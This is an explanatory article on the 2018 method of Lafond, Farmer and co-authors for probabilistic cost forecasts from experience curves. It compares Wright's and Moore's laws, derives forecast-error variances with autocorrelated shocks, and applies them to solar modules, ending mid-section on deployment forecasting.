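# Distributional forecasts from experience curves: the method of Lafond, Farmer and co-authors (2018)

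## Experience curves and the need for forecast ranges

An experience curve describes how the cost of a product falls as its makers gain practice. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost per unit drops by about the same percentage. Energy planners use these curves to estimate what a technology will cost once the world has built much more of it, and they usually take a single number from the curve. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, showed how to forecast a range of future costs with probabilities instead. They tested the method on the histories of 51 products and technologies, then used it to forecast the price of solar panels.

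### Wright's law

The experience curve goes back to a 1936 article by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright was apparently inspired by the mass production of cars and the dream of a family aeroplane, and wanted to know how production quantity affects cost. Wright plotted the cost of an aeroplane, or a component of that cost, against the aeroplane's place in the production sequence. The points formed a curve that dropped steeply and then flattened out, and that became a straight line on logarithmic scales.

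A logarithm turns multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic axis the step from 10 aircraft to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200, because both are doublings. A straight line on two such axes therefore means that equal percentage increases in the number built go with equal percentage falls in cost. Written as a formula, this is Wright's law:

y = y₀ + ωx

Here y is the logarithm of unit cost, and x is the logarithm of experience, measured as the total number of units made so far (cumulative production). The constant y₀ is the log cost of the first unit. The slope ω is the experience exponent, which is negative when costs fall.

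The exponent ω is hard to picture, so most people quote the learning rate instead, which is the percentage fall in cost per doubling of experience. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^ω. Lafond and colleagues estimate ω = −0.38 for solar modules (the panels themselves, without installation). Since 2^−0.38 is about 0.77, each doubling cuts the cost to about 77% of its previous level, a learning rate of 23%. They call the 23% a "progress ratio", but that term usually refers to the 77%, as in Alberth's *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007).

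Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber shows how strong the effect can be. The five aircraft that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. Mishina fits a curve to the monthly records and estimates that labour hours per aircraft fell by 27.9% with every doubling of output.

Costs often behave this way, but it is less clear why. Wright thought that workers became more proficient, design changes interrupted them less, longer runs spread the time for setting up machines over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. As Mishina points out, Adam Smith had given nearly the same reasons for the productivity of a pin factory, but Smith was writing about scale, meaning pins made per day rather than the total ever made. Wright may not have cared about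 the difference. The data came from fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in another, so it made little sense to measure output per month. In most later data, annual and cumulative output rise together, so statistics alone can hardly separate learning from economies of scale. Lafond and colleagues prefer the name "Wright's law" partly because it does not commit them to a particular mechanism.

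### Forecasting from a date or from a production total

The main rival to Wright's law leaves production out altogether. Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Other researchers then found steady exponential improvement in many products that have nothing to do with computing, though mostly at much slower rates. The generalised form of Moore's law is that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much anyone produces:

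y = y₀ + μt

Here t is time in years, y₀ is the log cost at the start, and μ (mu) is the yearly change in log cost. With μ = −0.10, cost falls by a little under 10% a year.

Moore's law can forecast the cost of a solar module in 2030 from the date alone, while Wright's law requires a figure for cumulative production by then. A forecast from Wright's law is therefore conditional on the path of future production, which it treats as known. If cumulative production grows eightfold (three doublings), an exponent of −0.38 reduces the cost to about 45% of its starting level, whether the growth takes five years or twenty.

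The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law matters most for policy. A government weighing a subsidy for solar power can't use Moore's law to estimate how much the subsidy would lower prices, because under that law extra production has no effect on price. Wright's law does give an estimate, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that this causal link is not well established, although the correlation is. If lower prices bring in more buyers, falling costs also cause some of the growth in production.

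### What a single figure leaves out

Either law yields a point forecast, a single number for one date or one level of experience, which is risky to rely on when money is at stake. Alberth warns that an error of two percentage points in the learning rate can shift the break-even point substantially. For example, if a new energy source costs three times as much as the fuel it would replace and its learning rate is 20%, cumulative production must grow about 30-fold before the two costs are equal. At a learning rate of 18%, production must grow about 46-fold, and at 22%, about 21-fold.

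This happened with Brazilian ethanol. Alberth went back through its price history and used the experience curve at each date to forecast the total buyers would have to pay above the price of petrol before ethanol became competitive. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten or more until buyers had paid about 70% of the true total. Human experts have no obvious advantage. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They argue that a point forecast has limited value unless it is very accurate, and that it can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take the number too seriously.

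The planner lacks a distributional forecast, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Forecasters often summarise such a forecast with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Two technologies with the same central forecast can have very different intervals, and a planner who must stay within a budget or choose between them would treat them differently.

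### Two tests with different verdicts

Attaching realistic probabilities to a forecast requires knowing how wrong similar forecasts tend to be. Researchers measure this by hindcasting. They pick a past date, fit the model only to data from before it, forecast what came after, and compare the forecast with what happened. Then they move the date forward and repeat. This is a harder test than fitting a line closely to existing data.

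Alberth's study, published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2008 after a 2007 working paper, did this for 12 technologies, among them the Ford Model T, memory chips, solar modules and several plastics. Starting from the first two data points of each series, Alberth fitted an experience curve, forecast the price after one to six further doublings of experience, then added the next data point and repeated the process. At one doubling, typically two to six years ahead, there were up to 130 forecasts. Their logarithmic errors were symmetrical and averaged close to zero, but in money terms actual prices were on average higher than the forecasts. This is because a price twice the forecast and a price half the forecast are equally large errors in logarithms, but the first costs more than the second saves. At six doublings, only four technologies remained. All 12 technologies had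 also been successes, as Alberth acknowledges, so the results may overstate the method's accuracy.

Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth found the experience curve vastly superior to a simple time trend, which is the form of Moore's law. A larger test by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found a much smaller difference. It used cost and production data for 62 technologies to compare six proposed laws by hindcasting. Wright's law performed best, but Moore's law was close behind, with a slight disadvantage at long horizons. A law that related cost to annual production alone did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information that annual production lacks. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it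 from the final comparison. An extra parameter can easily make forecasts worse when the data series are short and noisy.

The near-tie deserves more weight than Alberth's conclusion because it is based on five times as many technologies. Lafond and colleagues also got similar results with their own data. The near-tie occurs because production grows steadily in most industries.

Neither study gave planners probabilities, though. Nagy and colleagues forecast a price of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030 for electricity from home solar systems, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. But the range marked the expected size of the error, and they said its edges were not confidence limits, so a reader could not tell how likely a price above 11 cents was.

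### A random walk for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond supplied the missing probabilities for Moore's law, in a paper that the journal *Research Policy* published in 2016. Their first step was to change how the model treats surprises. Earlier studies had drawn a trend line through the log costs and regarded each year's distance from the line as a separate accident. Under that model a bad year leaves no trace, and the next year's cost is back near the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

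yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year's log cost is the previous year's plus the usual trend μ (the drift) and a random shock n. The shocks add up because nothing pulls the cost back to its earlier trend line, so the range of possible costs widens the further ahead one looks, even if one knows the trend exactly. In practice one has to estimate the trend from a few years of data, and the effect of any error in that estimate also grows with the horizon.

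The standard deviation measures the typical size of the shocks. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the standard deviation of yearly changes in log cost is 0.02 for milk and 0.38 for memory chips, so a 20% miss would be extraordinary for milk but ordinary for chips. Their formula for the expected error accounts for this volatility, the number of past years in the estimate, and the forecast horizon. They divided each actual error by its expected size, which let them pool thousands of errors from different technologies and compare them with one predicted distribution. Pooling mattered because many of the series covered only 15 or 20 years, too few to test the formula on one technology at a time.

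Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Each forecast used only the latest five yearly changes in cost and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but when the model treated yearly shocks as independent, it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. They corrected for this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. The carry-over that fitted best was 0.63, while direct estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25, a value that their tests rejected. The hindcasts therefore support the predicted growth of uncertainty over time better than the exact width of the ranges, which partly reflects a carry-over value chosen to match the errors.

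For solar modules they used 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The drift was −0.10 and the standard deviation 0.15. They concluded that modules would very probably keep getting cheaper by about 10% a year, but that there was roughly a 5% chance that the 2030 price would equal or exceed the 2013 price. The 5% can be checked from their rounded figures. Seventeen years of drift lower the log cost by 1.7, and the standard deviation of the forecast for 2030 is about 1.03. An unchanged price would therefore be about 1.65 standard deviations above the centre, and a normal distribution has 5% of its probability beyond that point. The same figures give a median price of about 15 cents per watt and a 95% prediction interval from roughly 2 cents to $1.13. A planner who saw only the median would not know how wide this range is.

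One can also use such a forecast to rank competing technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagined a technology that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and did not get cheaper on average. They calculated that solar would have an even chance of undercutting it by about 2024.

Farmer and Lafond's model forecast costs from time alone, without considering production, so it could not give the odds of meeting a price target if a government doubled the rate of installation. Experience curves could take production into account, but the studies that had tested them lacked a theory of how large the forecast errors should be. Lafond and colleagues observe that without such a theory, nobody can tell whether an error is statistically large or small, or whether it makes sense to pool the errors for a volatile technology with those for a stable one. In their 2018 paper, they extended the approach to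 Wright's law. They modeled each year's change in cost as a response to the change in experience plus a random shock, and derived from this how large the forecast errors are likely to be.

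## How the method calculates forecast uncertainty

The width of a forecast range depends on what the model assumes about a cost that is off its curve today. Researchers usually fit experience curves in levels, which means that they regress log cost on log experience, with independent noise each year:

yₜ = y₀ + ωxₜ + ιₜ

Here ι (iota) is the noise in year t. Lafond and colleagues work with yearly changes instead. If Y is the change in log cost over a year and X is the change in log experience, their basic model is

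Yₜ = ωXₜ + ηₜ

where η (eta) is a random shock, drawn independently each year from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².

Shocks accumulate in this model, as they do in the random walk for Moore's law. If a shortage of materials makes a product 20% more expensive than its curve implies, next year's expected cost is back on the curve in the levels model, but in the model in changes the extra 20% remains until a later shock happens to cancel it.

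### The case for yearly changes

Lafond and colleagues think it is more natural to assume that a gain in experience produces a gain in technology than that a level of experience determines a level of technology. They also ran three statistical checks, and all three somewhat favoured modelling changes rather than levels.

Lafond, Farmer and co-authors compared regressions on levels and on changes in three ways. First, they used the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 when neighbouring residuals (distances from the fitted line) are unrelated and close to 0 when they are very similar. For about half of the technologies, the levels regression had a Durbin–Watson statistic smaller than its R², the share of variation that the line explains. This is a warning sign of a spurious regression, in which two series appear related only because both have a trend. Second, the residuals generally had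 a higher variance in levels than in changes, so tests proposed by Andrew Harvey in 1980 mostly favoured changes. Third, they tested for cointegration. If cost and experience were cointegrated, each could drift over time, but the residuals from the levels regression would keep returning to zero. Augmented Dickey–Fuller tests generally found no sign of this.

This evidence is suggestive at best, and Lafond and colleagues say that they did not test for cointegration rigorously. Such tests are unreliable in small samples, and most of their series are short. They also concede that using changes rather than levels does not solve the problem of spurious regression here. Their model has no intercept, and experience grows at a nearly steady rate in most of the data, so the regression roughly divides the average change in cost by the average growth of experience. It will produce an exponent even if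 the two are unrelated. They checked whether the forecast errors were compatible with their model, but not whether a spurious curve could have produced the same errors.

Lafond, Farmer and co-authors also considered convenience. They wanted one model for every technology, a formula for the forecast error, and a slope that they could estimate from a few years of data.

Work on other kinds of data suggests that the choice between modelling changes and modelling levels matters more for the range than for the central forecast. In *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, West and Lunsford (2025) found that when a series returns to a fixed level, the average error from modelling changes was generally only a tenth to a half of that from an appropriate model in levels. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2026) found that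 a random walk gave reasonably well-calibrated ranges 10 and 25 years ahead for economic variables that plausibly wander. For variables that plausibly return to a fixed level, the reasonably well-calibrated ranges came from a model that pulls forecasts back to that level.

Some technology costs return toward an average after a shock, which a random walk does not do. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) examined the cost of solar plants in 42 countries apart from the modules, which covers installation, permits and other equipment. Countries' costs moved closer together, with a country's gap from the global average shrinking by about 15% a year, so the forecast ranges from independent random walks were too wide. At that rate, the variance of the gap after ten years is about 3.5 times that of one year's shock, compared with 10 times for a random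 walk. Baumgärtner and Farmer still modelled year-to-year changes for the global average cost. That approach seems a reasonable default for a whole technology, but a poor one for a local cost that follows a larger market.

### Two sources of error

The calculation starts with the slope. Given the latest m yearly changes, Lafond and colleagues fit a line through the origin by least squares:

ω̂ = ΣXᵢYᵢ / ΣXᵢ²

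The hat marks an estimate, and the sums run over the m past years. Because the line is forced through the origin, the expected change in cost is zero in a year without new experience. The estimated variance of the shocks, σ̂², is the sum of the squared residuals divided by m − 1.

For example, if a hypothetical product's experience grows by about 35% a year (0.3 in logs), and its log cost changes by −0.15, −0.05, −0.20, −0.02 and −0.13 over five years, the estimated exponent is −0.37 and σ̂ is 0.074. This exponent corresponds to a learning rate of about 22%.

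For the forecast, let S be the total growth of log experience over the next τ years, which the method takes as known. The point forecast is today's log cost plus the estimated effect of that growth:

ŷ = yₜ + ω̂S

With ten more years of the same growth, S is 3 and log cost falls by 1.1, which brings cost down to a third of its present level. This is a forecast of the median cost. The range around it is symmetrical in logarithms, so in money it extends further above the median than below it.

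Subtracting the forecast from the actual outcome leaves two terms:

error = (ω − ω̂)S + (sum of the τ future shocks)

The future shocks are independent, each with variance σ², so their sum has variance τσ². The slope is wrong because past shocks contaminated the data behind it, and its variance is σ²/ΣXᵢ². Multiplying a wrong slope by S multiplies its variance by S². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances simply add:

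variance = σ²(τ + S²/ΣXᵢ²)

If experience grows by the same amount r every year, past and future, then S is τr and ΣXᵢ² is mr². The growth rate cancels out:

variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

This is exactly the formula that Farmer and Lafond used for Moore's law with independent shocks. (Uneven growth of experience changes the second term, which matters for comparing the two laws.)

The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks, and more past data cannot reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. It grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong slope adds the same error every year in the same direction, whereas independent shocks partly cancel. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the estimation window, and at longer horizons the slope error contributes more to the uncertainty.

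With m = 5 and τ = 10, the bracket is 10 + 20 = 30, so two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the slope. With m = 40, the bracket is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, and the standard deviation, which sets the width of the range, is about 35% lower. For the invented product, the standard error of the exponent is 0.11, which becomes 0.33 after multiplying by S. Future shocks contribute a standard deviation of 0.23, and the combined standard deviation is 0.40.

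Old data help only if the exponent has stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond checked the equivalent assumption for Moore's law by lengthening the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, and the forecast errors shrank roughly as the formula predicts. Few of their series were long enough to test much longer windows.

### Shocks that carry over

So far the model treats each year's shock as independent of the last, but in the data a year in which costs rise unexpectedly tends to be followed by another. This may be partly because yearly figures are often averages over the year, as Farmer and Lafond note. The economist Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk in this way makes neighbouring changes positively correlated.

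Lafond and colleagues therefore replaced η with autocorrelated noise:

Yₜ = ωXₜ + uₜ + ρuₜ₋₁

Each shock u enters in full in its own year, and a share ρ (rho) of it enters again the following year. Its effect on the cost level is permanent and comes to 1 + ρ times the original shock. Lafond, Farmer and co-authors add this carry-over to capture some of the correlation in the data and to raise the predicted errors until they match the observed ones. The second reason makes a good match between predicted and observed errors less impressive.

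The point forecast does not change. Farmer and Lafond tried using the latest residual to adjust forecasts from Moore's law, but this reduced squared errors by only a few per cent, even one year ahead.

The range does change, and the future shocks show why. Over τ years they add up to:

ρ × (the latest past shock) + (1 + ρ) × (each future shock except the last) + (the last shock)

The last shock has had no time to carry over. One year ahead, the sum contains only the carried-over part of the latest past shock and one new shock, with variance (1 + ρ²)σᵤ², where σᵤ² is the variance of u. That is also the variance of the noise in any single year, which is what the residuals measure. The one-year range is therefore almost the same as with independent noise. At long horizons nearly every shock has had time to carry over, and each contributes (1 + ρ)²σᵤ². Compared with independent noise of the same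 yearly size, the variance grows by a factor that approaches

(1 + ρ)² / (1 + ρ²)

At ρ = 0.19 the factor is 1.37, or about 37% more variance, which makes the range about 17% wider.

The past shocks behind the slope error overlap in the same way. To keep track of them, Lafond and colleagues define Hᵢ = −SXᵢ/ΣXᵢ², the amount by which a unit of noise in past year i shifts the forecast error through the slope. Numbering the past changes from 1 to m, the full variance is

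σᵤ² [ρ²H₁² + Σ(Hᵢ + ρHᵢ₊₁)² + (ρ + Hₘ)² + (τ − 1)(1 + ρ)² + 1]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to m − 1. The preprint of September 2017 repeats this formula for the solar forecast with a misprint: ρ² stands in place of ρ inside the sum. Anyone who copied that version would get a variance about 5% too small for a ten-year forecast with m = 40, ρ = 0.19 and steady growth.

With steady growth of experience, every Hᵢ equals −τ/m and the expression shortens to

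σᵤ² [−2ρ + (1 + 2(m − 1)ρ/m + ρ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

The table gives the result as a multiple of the yearly noise variance, (1 + ρ²)σᵤ².

| Past changes (m) | Years ahead (τ) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.19 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 45.9 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 20.2 |

The increase in variance at ten years is 28% with m = 5 and 33% with m = 40. The factor approaches its limit of 1.37 only when both the horizon and the window are long. Multiplying τ + τ²/m by 1.37 gives a useful approximation for a technology with decades of data, but it overstates the variance when m is 5.

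### Choosing ρ

Lafond and colleagues estimated ρ separately for each of their 51 technologies by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. They discarded nine estimates with absolute values above 0.99, because such values might mean that the model did not fit. They averaged the rest to get 0.19, which they used for every technology.

The individual estimates of ρ vary widely around the average. They are −0.57 for hard disk drives, −0.02 for solar modules and 0.75 for wind turbines. If 0.75 were the true value for wind, using the shared value would make the long-horizon variance about 30% too small. But the wind estimate comes from 19 years of data, and most of the others come from fewer. Farmer and Lafond had described the same choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single value is wrong for most technologies, but separate estimates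 from such short series would be so erratic that they would probably make the forecasts worse. A shared, known ρ also keeps the error formula simple enough to write down.

Several of the discarded estimates, including those for phenol and beer, were −1. At that value each shock fully reverses a year later and the long-horizon factor is zero, which is equivalent to the levels model. These estimates imply that the costs return to their experience curves. They may not, because in short series maximum likelihood often gives estimates of exactly ±1 even when the true value is well inside those limits. Still, the averaging excluded the series that looked least like the chosen model.

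Lafond and colleagues also estimated ρ from the forecast errors, for example by finding the value that brought the errors' distribution closest to the theoretical one. These methods gave a ρ of about 0.4, which implies 69% more variance at long horizons than independent noise. They didn't adopt this estimate because it changed with the estimation window and the longest horizon included, which suggests that the model is misspecified or that its parameters change over time. Another reason was that the theoretical distribution is only approximate, which biases the method. They used the plain average instead, "for simplicity".

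As with Moore's law, the forecast errors look more strongly correlated than the individual series do. A single ρ may be compensating for other faults in the model, such as a failure to account for shifting trends. A cautious planner could reasonably use ρ = 0.4, which makes a long-range interval about 11% wider than 0.19 does. Baumgärtner and Farmer still used 0.19 for solar modules and wind turbines in November 2026, without estimating it again.

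### From a variance to a range

A prediction interval depends on the shape of the forecast error's distribution as well as its variance. If the shocks are normal and their true variance is known, the forecast error is also normal because it is a sum of independent normal shocks. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the point forecast.

In practice σ² is an estimate, and five yearly changes can happen to vary unusually little, which makes the interval too narrow. Student's t distribution allows for this with heavier tails than the normal distribution. It applies when a normal error is divided by a standard deviation estimated independently of that error, and its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here m − 1. With m = 5, the 95% interval has to extend 2.78 estimated standard deviations on either side of the central forecast. With m = 40, it has to extend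 2.02, which is close enough to the normal distribution's 1.96 to use the normal distribution instead.

For the hypothetical product, the ten-year standard deviation with ρ = 0.19 is 0.46. A normal distribution would put the future cost between 14% and 82% of today's, and a Student's t distribution would put it between 9% and 119%. A planner who used the normal distribution would rule out a cost increase, although five years of data are too few to exclude one.

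Student's distribution is only approximate when the noise is autocorrelated. The latest shock affects both the residuals used to estimate σ and the following year's costs, so the forecast error and its estimated size are no longer independent. To see how much this matters, Lafond and colleagues simulated 200 technologies over 50 years, with ω = −0.3, σ = 0.1 and a strong carry-over of ρ = 0.6. All the technologies had the same production history, with average growth of 10% a year. They then made forecasts from the simulated data and divided each error by its predicted size.

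With the correct ρ, the errors came very close to the predicted distribution. They still departed from it slightly when m was 5 and the variance was estimated, but less so with 40 past changes or the true variance. Part of the departure came from overlapping windows, because successive forecasts for one technology reuse much of the same data. The errors looked like independent draws from a normal distribution when Lafond, Farmer and co-authors generated 198,000 separate seven-year series, used the true variance and made one forecast from each.

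These simulations check the algebra assuming that the model is true and ρ is known, so they can't show that real shocks are normal. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavier-than-normal tails in their errors. In their simulations, heavy-tailed shocks enlarged the errors mainly at short horizons and made little difference at long ones.

For tests with five-year windows, Lafond and colleagues compared the real errors with errors from simulated datasets of the same size and shape, so that the comparison did not depend on the Student approximation. For solar modules, with about 40 years of data, they used the normal distribution as the reference.

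## What cumulative production adds to a time trend

Wright's law requires a count of every unit ever made, which doesn't exist for most products. Records usually begin after an industry is established, so total recorded output omits the earlier units and what makers learned from producing them.

### Reconstructing early production

Lafond and colleagues fill this gap with a method that economists use to estimate accumulated research spending. They assume that production had always grown at the average rate found in the data. If output in the first recorded year is Q₀ and the growth rate is g, output was Q₀/(1 + g) one year earlier, Q₀/(1 + g)² the year before that, and so on back indefinitely. These terms add up to a simple expression:

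initial experience = Q₀ / g

Lafond, Farmer and co-authors calculate the growth rate g from production in the first and last recorded years, and add each year's output to cumulative production. A year's output counts only from the following year, so costs respond to production with a lag. Constructing experience in slightly different ways barely changed the pooled results, because growth rates of production are very persistent.

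The estimated initial stock hardly matters for solar modules, where it is less than one megawatt, but it matters a great deal for milk. Milk production grew by about 0.8% a year over 78 years of data, so the formula assigns milk an initial stock of roughly 125 years' output. Another year's output adds little to that stock, so experience grows by only 0.7% a year. Over the same period, milk improved by about 2% a year on a measure of performance that stands in for cost. Attributing this 2% improvement to 0.7% growth in experience gives an exponent of −2.59.

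Taken literally, this means that each doubling of experience cuts the cost of milk to a sixth, a learning rate of 83%. But at 0.7% growth a year, experience takes about a century to double. If experience had started at a single year's output, it would have grown by an average of about 6% a year, and dividing the improvement by that growth would give an exponent of about −0.3. The exponent for milk therefore depends mostly on an assumption about production before the records began.

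Seven of the 51 technologies have exponents steeper than −1, so their costs more than halve with every doubling of experience. In all seven, experience grew by less than 6% a year. Lafond and colleagues apply the correction to every product and acknowledge that it is largely untested. The correction does little harm to a forecast if production keeps growing at its usual rate, because the inflated exponent is multiplied by an equally deflated growth rate, but it would mislead anyone who took the exponent as a measure of how fast producers such as dairy farmers learn.

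### Two trends that look like a learning curve

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that a product will follow Wright's law whenever its cost falls exponentially and its experience grows exponentially. Suppose log experience rises by r each year and log cost changes by μ. For each unit that log experience gains, log cost changes by μ/r. The points lie on a straight line with that slope:

ω = μ / r

This is Sahal's identity. For solar modules μ is −0.121 and r is 0.318, so μ/r is −0.38, the same as the exponent that Lafond and colleagues estimate by regression. The identity holds whatever causes the two trends. If the cost of solar modules had fallen only because of university research, while production grew steadily for unrelated reasons, the data would still fit an experience curve.

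Real production doesn't grow steadily. The annual growth of solar production, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.20. Experience fluctuates less because it is the running total of production. When production grows by 10% a year, the total is about ten times the current year's output, so losing a fifth of that year's output lowers the total by only about 2%.

Lafond and colleagues worked out how strong the smoothing is. They assumed that log production follows a random walk with average growth g and independent yearly shocks of standard deviation σq. If the shocks are small, the variance of the yearly growth of log experience in the long run is approximately

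σx² ≈ σq² tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 when growth is slow and is always below 1, so experience fluctuates less than production. At g = 0.10, the standard deviation of experience is 22% of that of production.

The formula is a rough guide for individual technologies. For memory chips it predicts a standard deviation of 0.14, close to the measured 0.153. For solar, with g = 0.315 and σq = 0.202, it predicts about 0.08, but the measured value is 0.133. *Exact probability distribution function for the volatility of cumulative production* (Zadourian and Klümper, 2017) replaced the approximation with a recursive equation that gives the whole distribution of experience growth, for shocks of any shape. Its numerical results match the simple formula when the variance of the shocks is small and differ from it when the variance is larger. Solar's shocks are fairly small,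 so the approximation alone probably does not explain the gap. Another possible reason is that good and bad years for solar came in runs. The formula assumes independent shocks, and cumulative production smooths out a run of fast years less than a single one.

### The value of uneven growth

When experience grows smoothly, Wright's law is hard to distinguish from Moore's law, and the regression has less information about how costs respond to experience. If experience grew by exactly the same amount every year, the data could show only one ratio of cost change to experience growth. Years of unusually fast or slow growth provide more information.

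Lafond and colleagues put this into the formula for the forecast error. With independent shocks, the variance is

σ² [τ + (τ²/m) × r_f² / (r_p² + σx²)]

where r_p is the average past growth of log experience, r_f is its average future growth, and σx² is the variance of its past growth. A larger σx² makes the slope more precise and shrinks the second term. If future growth equals past growth, uneven growth reduces that term by about 15% for solar modules and 47% for wind turbines. For milk it makes practically no difference.

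The gain is small when the data series is long. For a ten-year solar forecast from 40 past changes, the expression in square brackets falls from 12.5 to 12.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. Future growth in experience can matter more. If log experience grew twice as fast, an error in the slope would have twice the effect on the forecast, and the expression would rise to about 18.5. If growth fell to 0.10 a year, the expression would fall to 10.2. Forecasts from Wright's law are therefore less precise for a rapid expansion, which is often the policy planners want to assess.

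### When the two laws disagree

The two laws give nearly the same forecast as long as cumulative solar production grows at its historical rate, but their forecasts differ when that rate changes. The table shows the median cost of a solar module after ten years as a percentage of its starting cost, using the exponent of −0.38 and the time trend of −0.121.

| Yearly growth of log experience | Experience multiplies by | Wright's law | Moore's law |
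|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 55 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.32 | 25 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 7.4 | 47% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 68% | 30% |

If growth fell from 0.32 to 0.10, Wright's law would put the median cost at more than twice the figure from Moore's law. Even so, it might be impossible to tell after ten years which law was right. With the method's usual carry-over of 0.19, the 95% prediction interval from Wright's law would run from 24% of the starting cost to almost double it, which includes the median from Moore's law. Distinguishing the laws would require data from many technologies with irregular production, or from a much longer period.

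Solar deployment will have to slow eventually. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current exponential rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Their median forecast for the cost of electricity from solar plants in 2050, including modules, installation and financing, is about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, with deployment taken from plausible decarbonisation scenarios, it is 12 to 15 dollars.

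The Wright's law figure is thus 50 to 90% higher, but Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast. They use Moore's law in their main text for simplicity, since it requires no production scenario. That choice is reasonable for a rough forecast of the cost of solar power in 2050, but not for judging a subsidy.

### Whether production causes the fall in cost

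Wright's law can be used to evaluate a subsidy only if extra production itself lowers the cost by about as much as the exponent implies. The model can't establish this because it has no separate time trend, so the entire average fall in cost is treated as an effect of experience.

Some of that fall may have other causes, such as research by companies and governments. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that a curve with experience as its only input attributes the savings from research to learning by doing. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Nordhaus argued in 2014 that ignoring outside innovation generally biases estimates of learning upwards. Adding a time trend to the regression is meant to correct for this, but when experience also grows steadily, the data can hardly separate its effect from the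 trend.

Falling costs may also increase production. Lafond and colleagues cite Nordhaus and a 2015 paper by Witajewski-Baltvilks and co-authors on this problem, which their model does not address. If a product's cost fell by 10% a year regardless of output, and its sales rose by 3% for every 1% fall in price, production and experience would both grow by about 30% a year. A regression would give an exponent of about −0.33 and a learning rate of 21%, even though making more of the product would not lower its cost.

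Funk and Magee's 2015 paper, *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, describes technologies that improved with hardly any production. Magee and co-authors reported in 2016 that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience did not grow exponentially, though they measured experience by yearly patents rather than units made. These cases show that production is not necessary for rapid improvement, but they leave open whether it helps in industries that produce a lot. Production could also lower costs indirectly. Sinclair and co-authors argued in 2000 that experience raises expectations of future output, which gives companies a reason to invest in research. A subsidy could then lower costs even without learning on the factory floor.

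If experience matters, costs should fall faster in years when experience grows faster than usual. Lafond and colleagues report the averages, standard deviations and exponents needed for a rough test of this relationship. For solar modules the slope is about −0.37, almost the same as the exponent, with a standard error of about 0.17. For wind turbines it is about −0.03, with a standard error of about 0.035, which shows no clear sign of an effect. Experience is measured with a lag, which makes the solar result somewhat more persuasive because buyers in one year cannot respond to the following year's price. But they can respond to a price fall that is already under way, and a slope barely two standard errors from zero for one technology is weak evidence.

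A better test needs production that rises for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, which first appeared in 2020, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer treated the Second World War as a natural experiment, in which outside events change one factor. Armed forces order more weapons because they are fighting, not because weapons have become cheaper, so price should affect demand much less than in an ordinary market. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer's summary, stimulating demand did cause prices to drop, but Wright's law and a general exponential trend had roughly the same predictive power.

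The wartime study is the strongest evidence here that production lowers costs, since it deals directly with reverse causation. It does not justify crediting the whole decline to production, and weapons built under wartime pressure may not be a good guide to solar panels. Judging a subsidy requires knowing how large the effect is, as well as whether it exists. If half of the fall in solar prices came from a time trend and half from experience, the exponent would be −0.19, and an extra doubling of experience would cut the price by 12% instead of 23%. In the slowdown to 0.10 a year, the median cost after ten years would be about 45% of its starting level, between the forecasts of the two laws. It would help a planner to try several such splits, because the prediction interval is calculated as if Wright's law were correct and so leaves out this uncertainty.

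### Forecasting deployment

Planners who use Wright's law often take future production from scenarios, which describe possible futures without assigning them probabilities. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) offer a forecast with probabilities. They collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that nearly all followed a similar S-curve, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.

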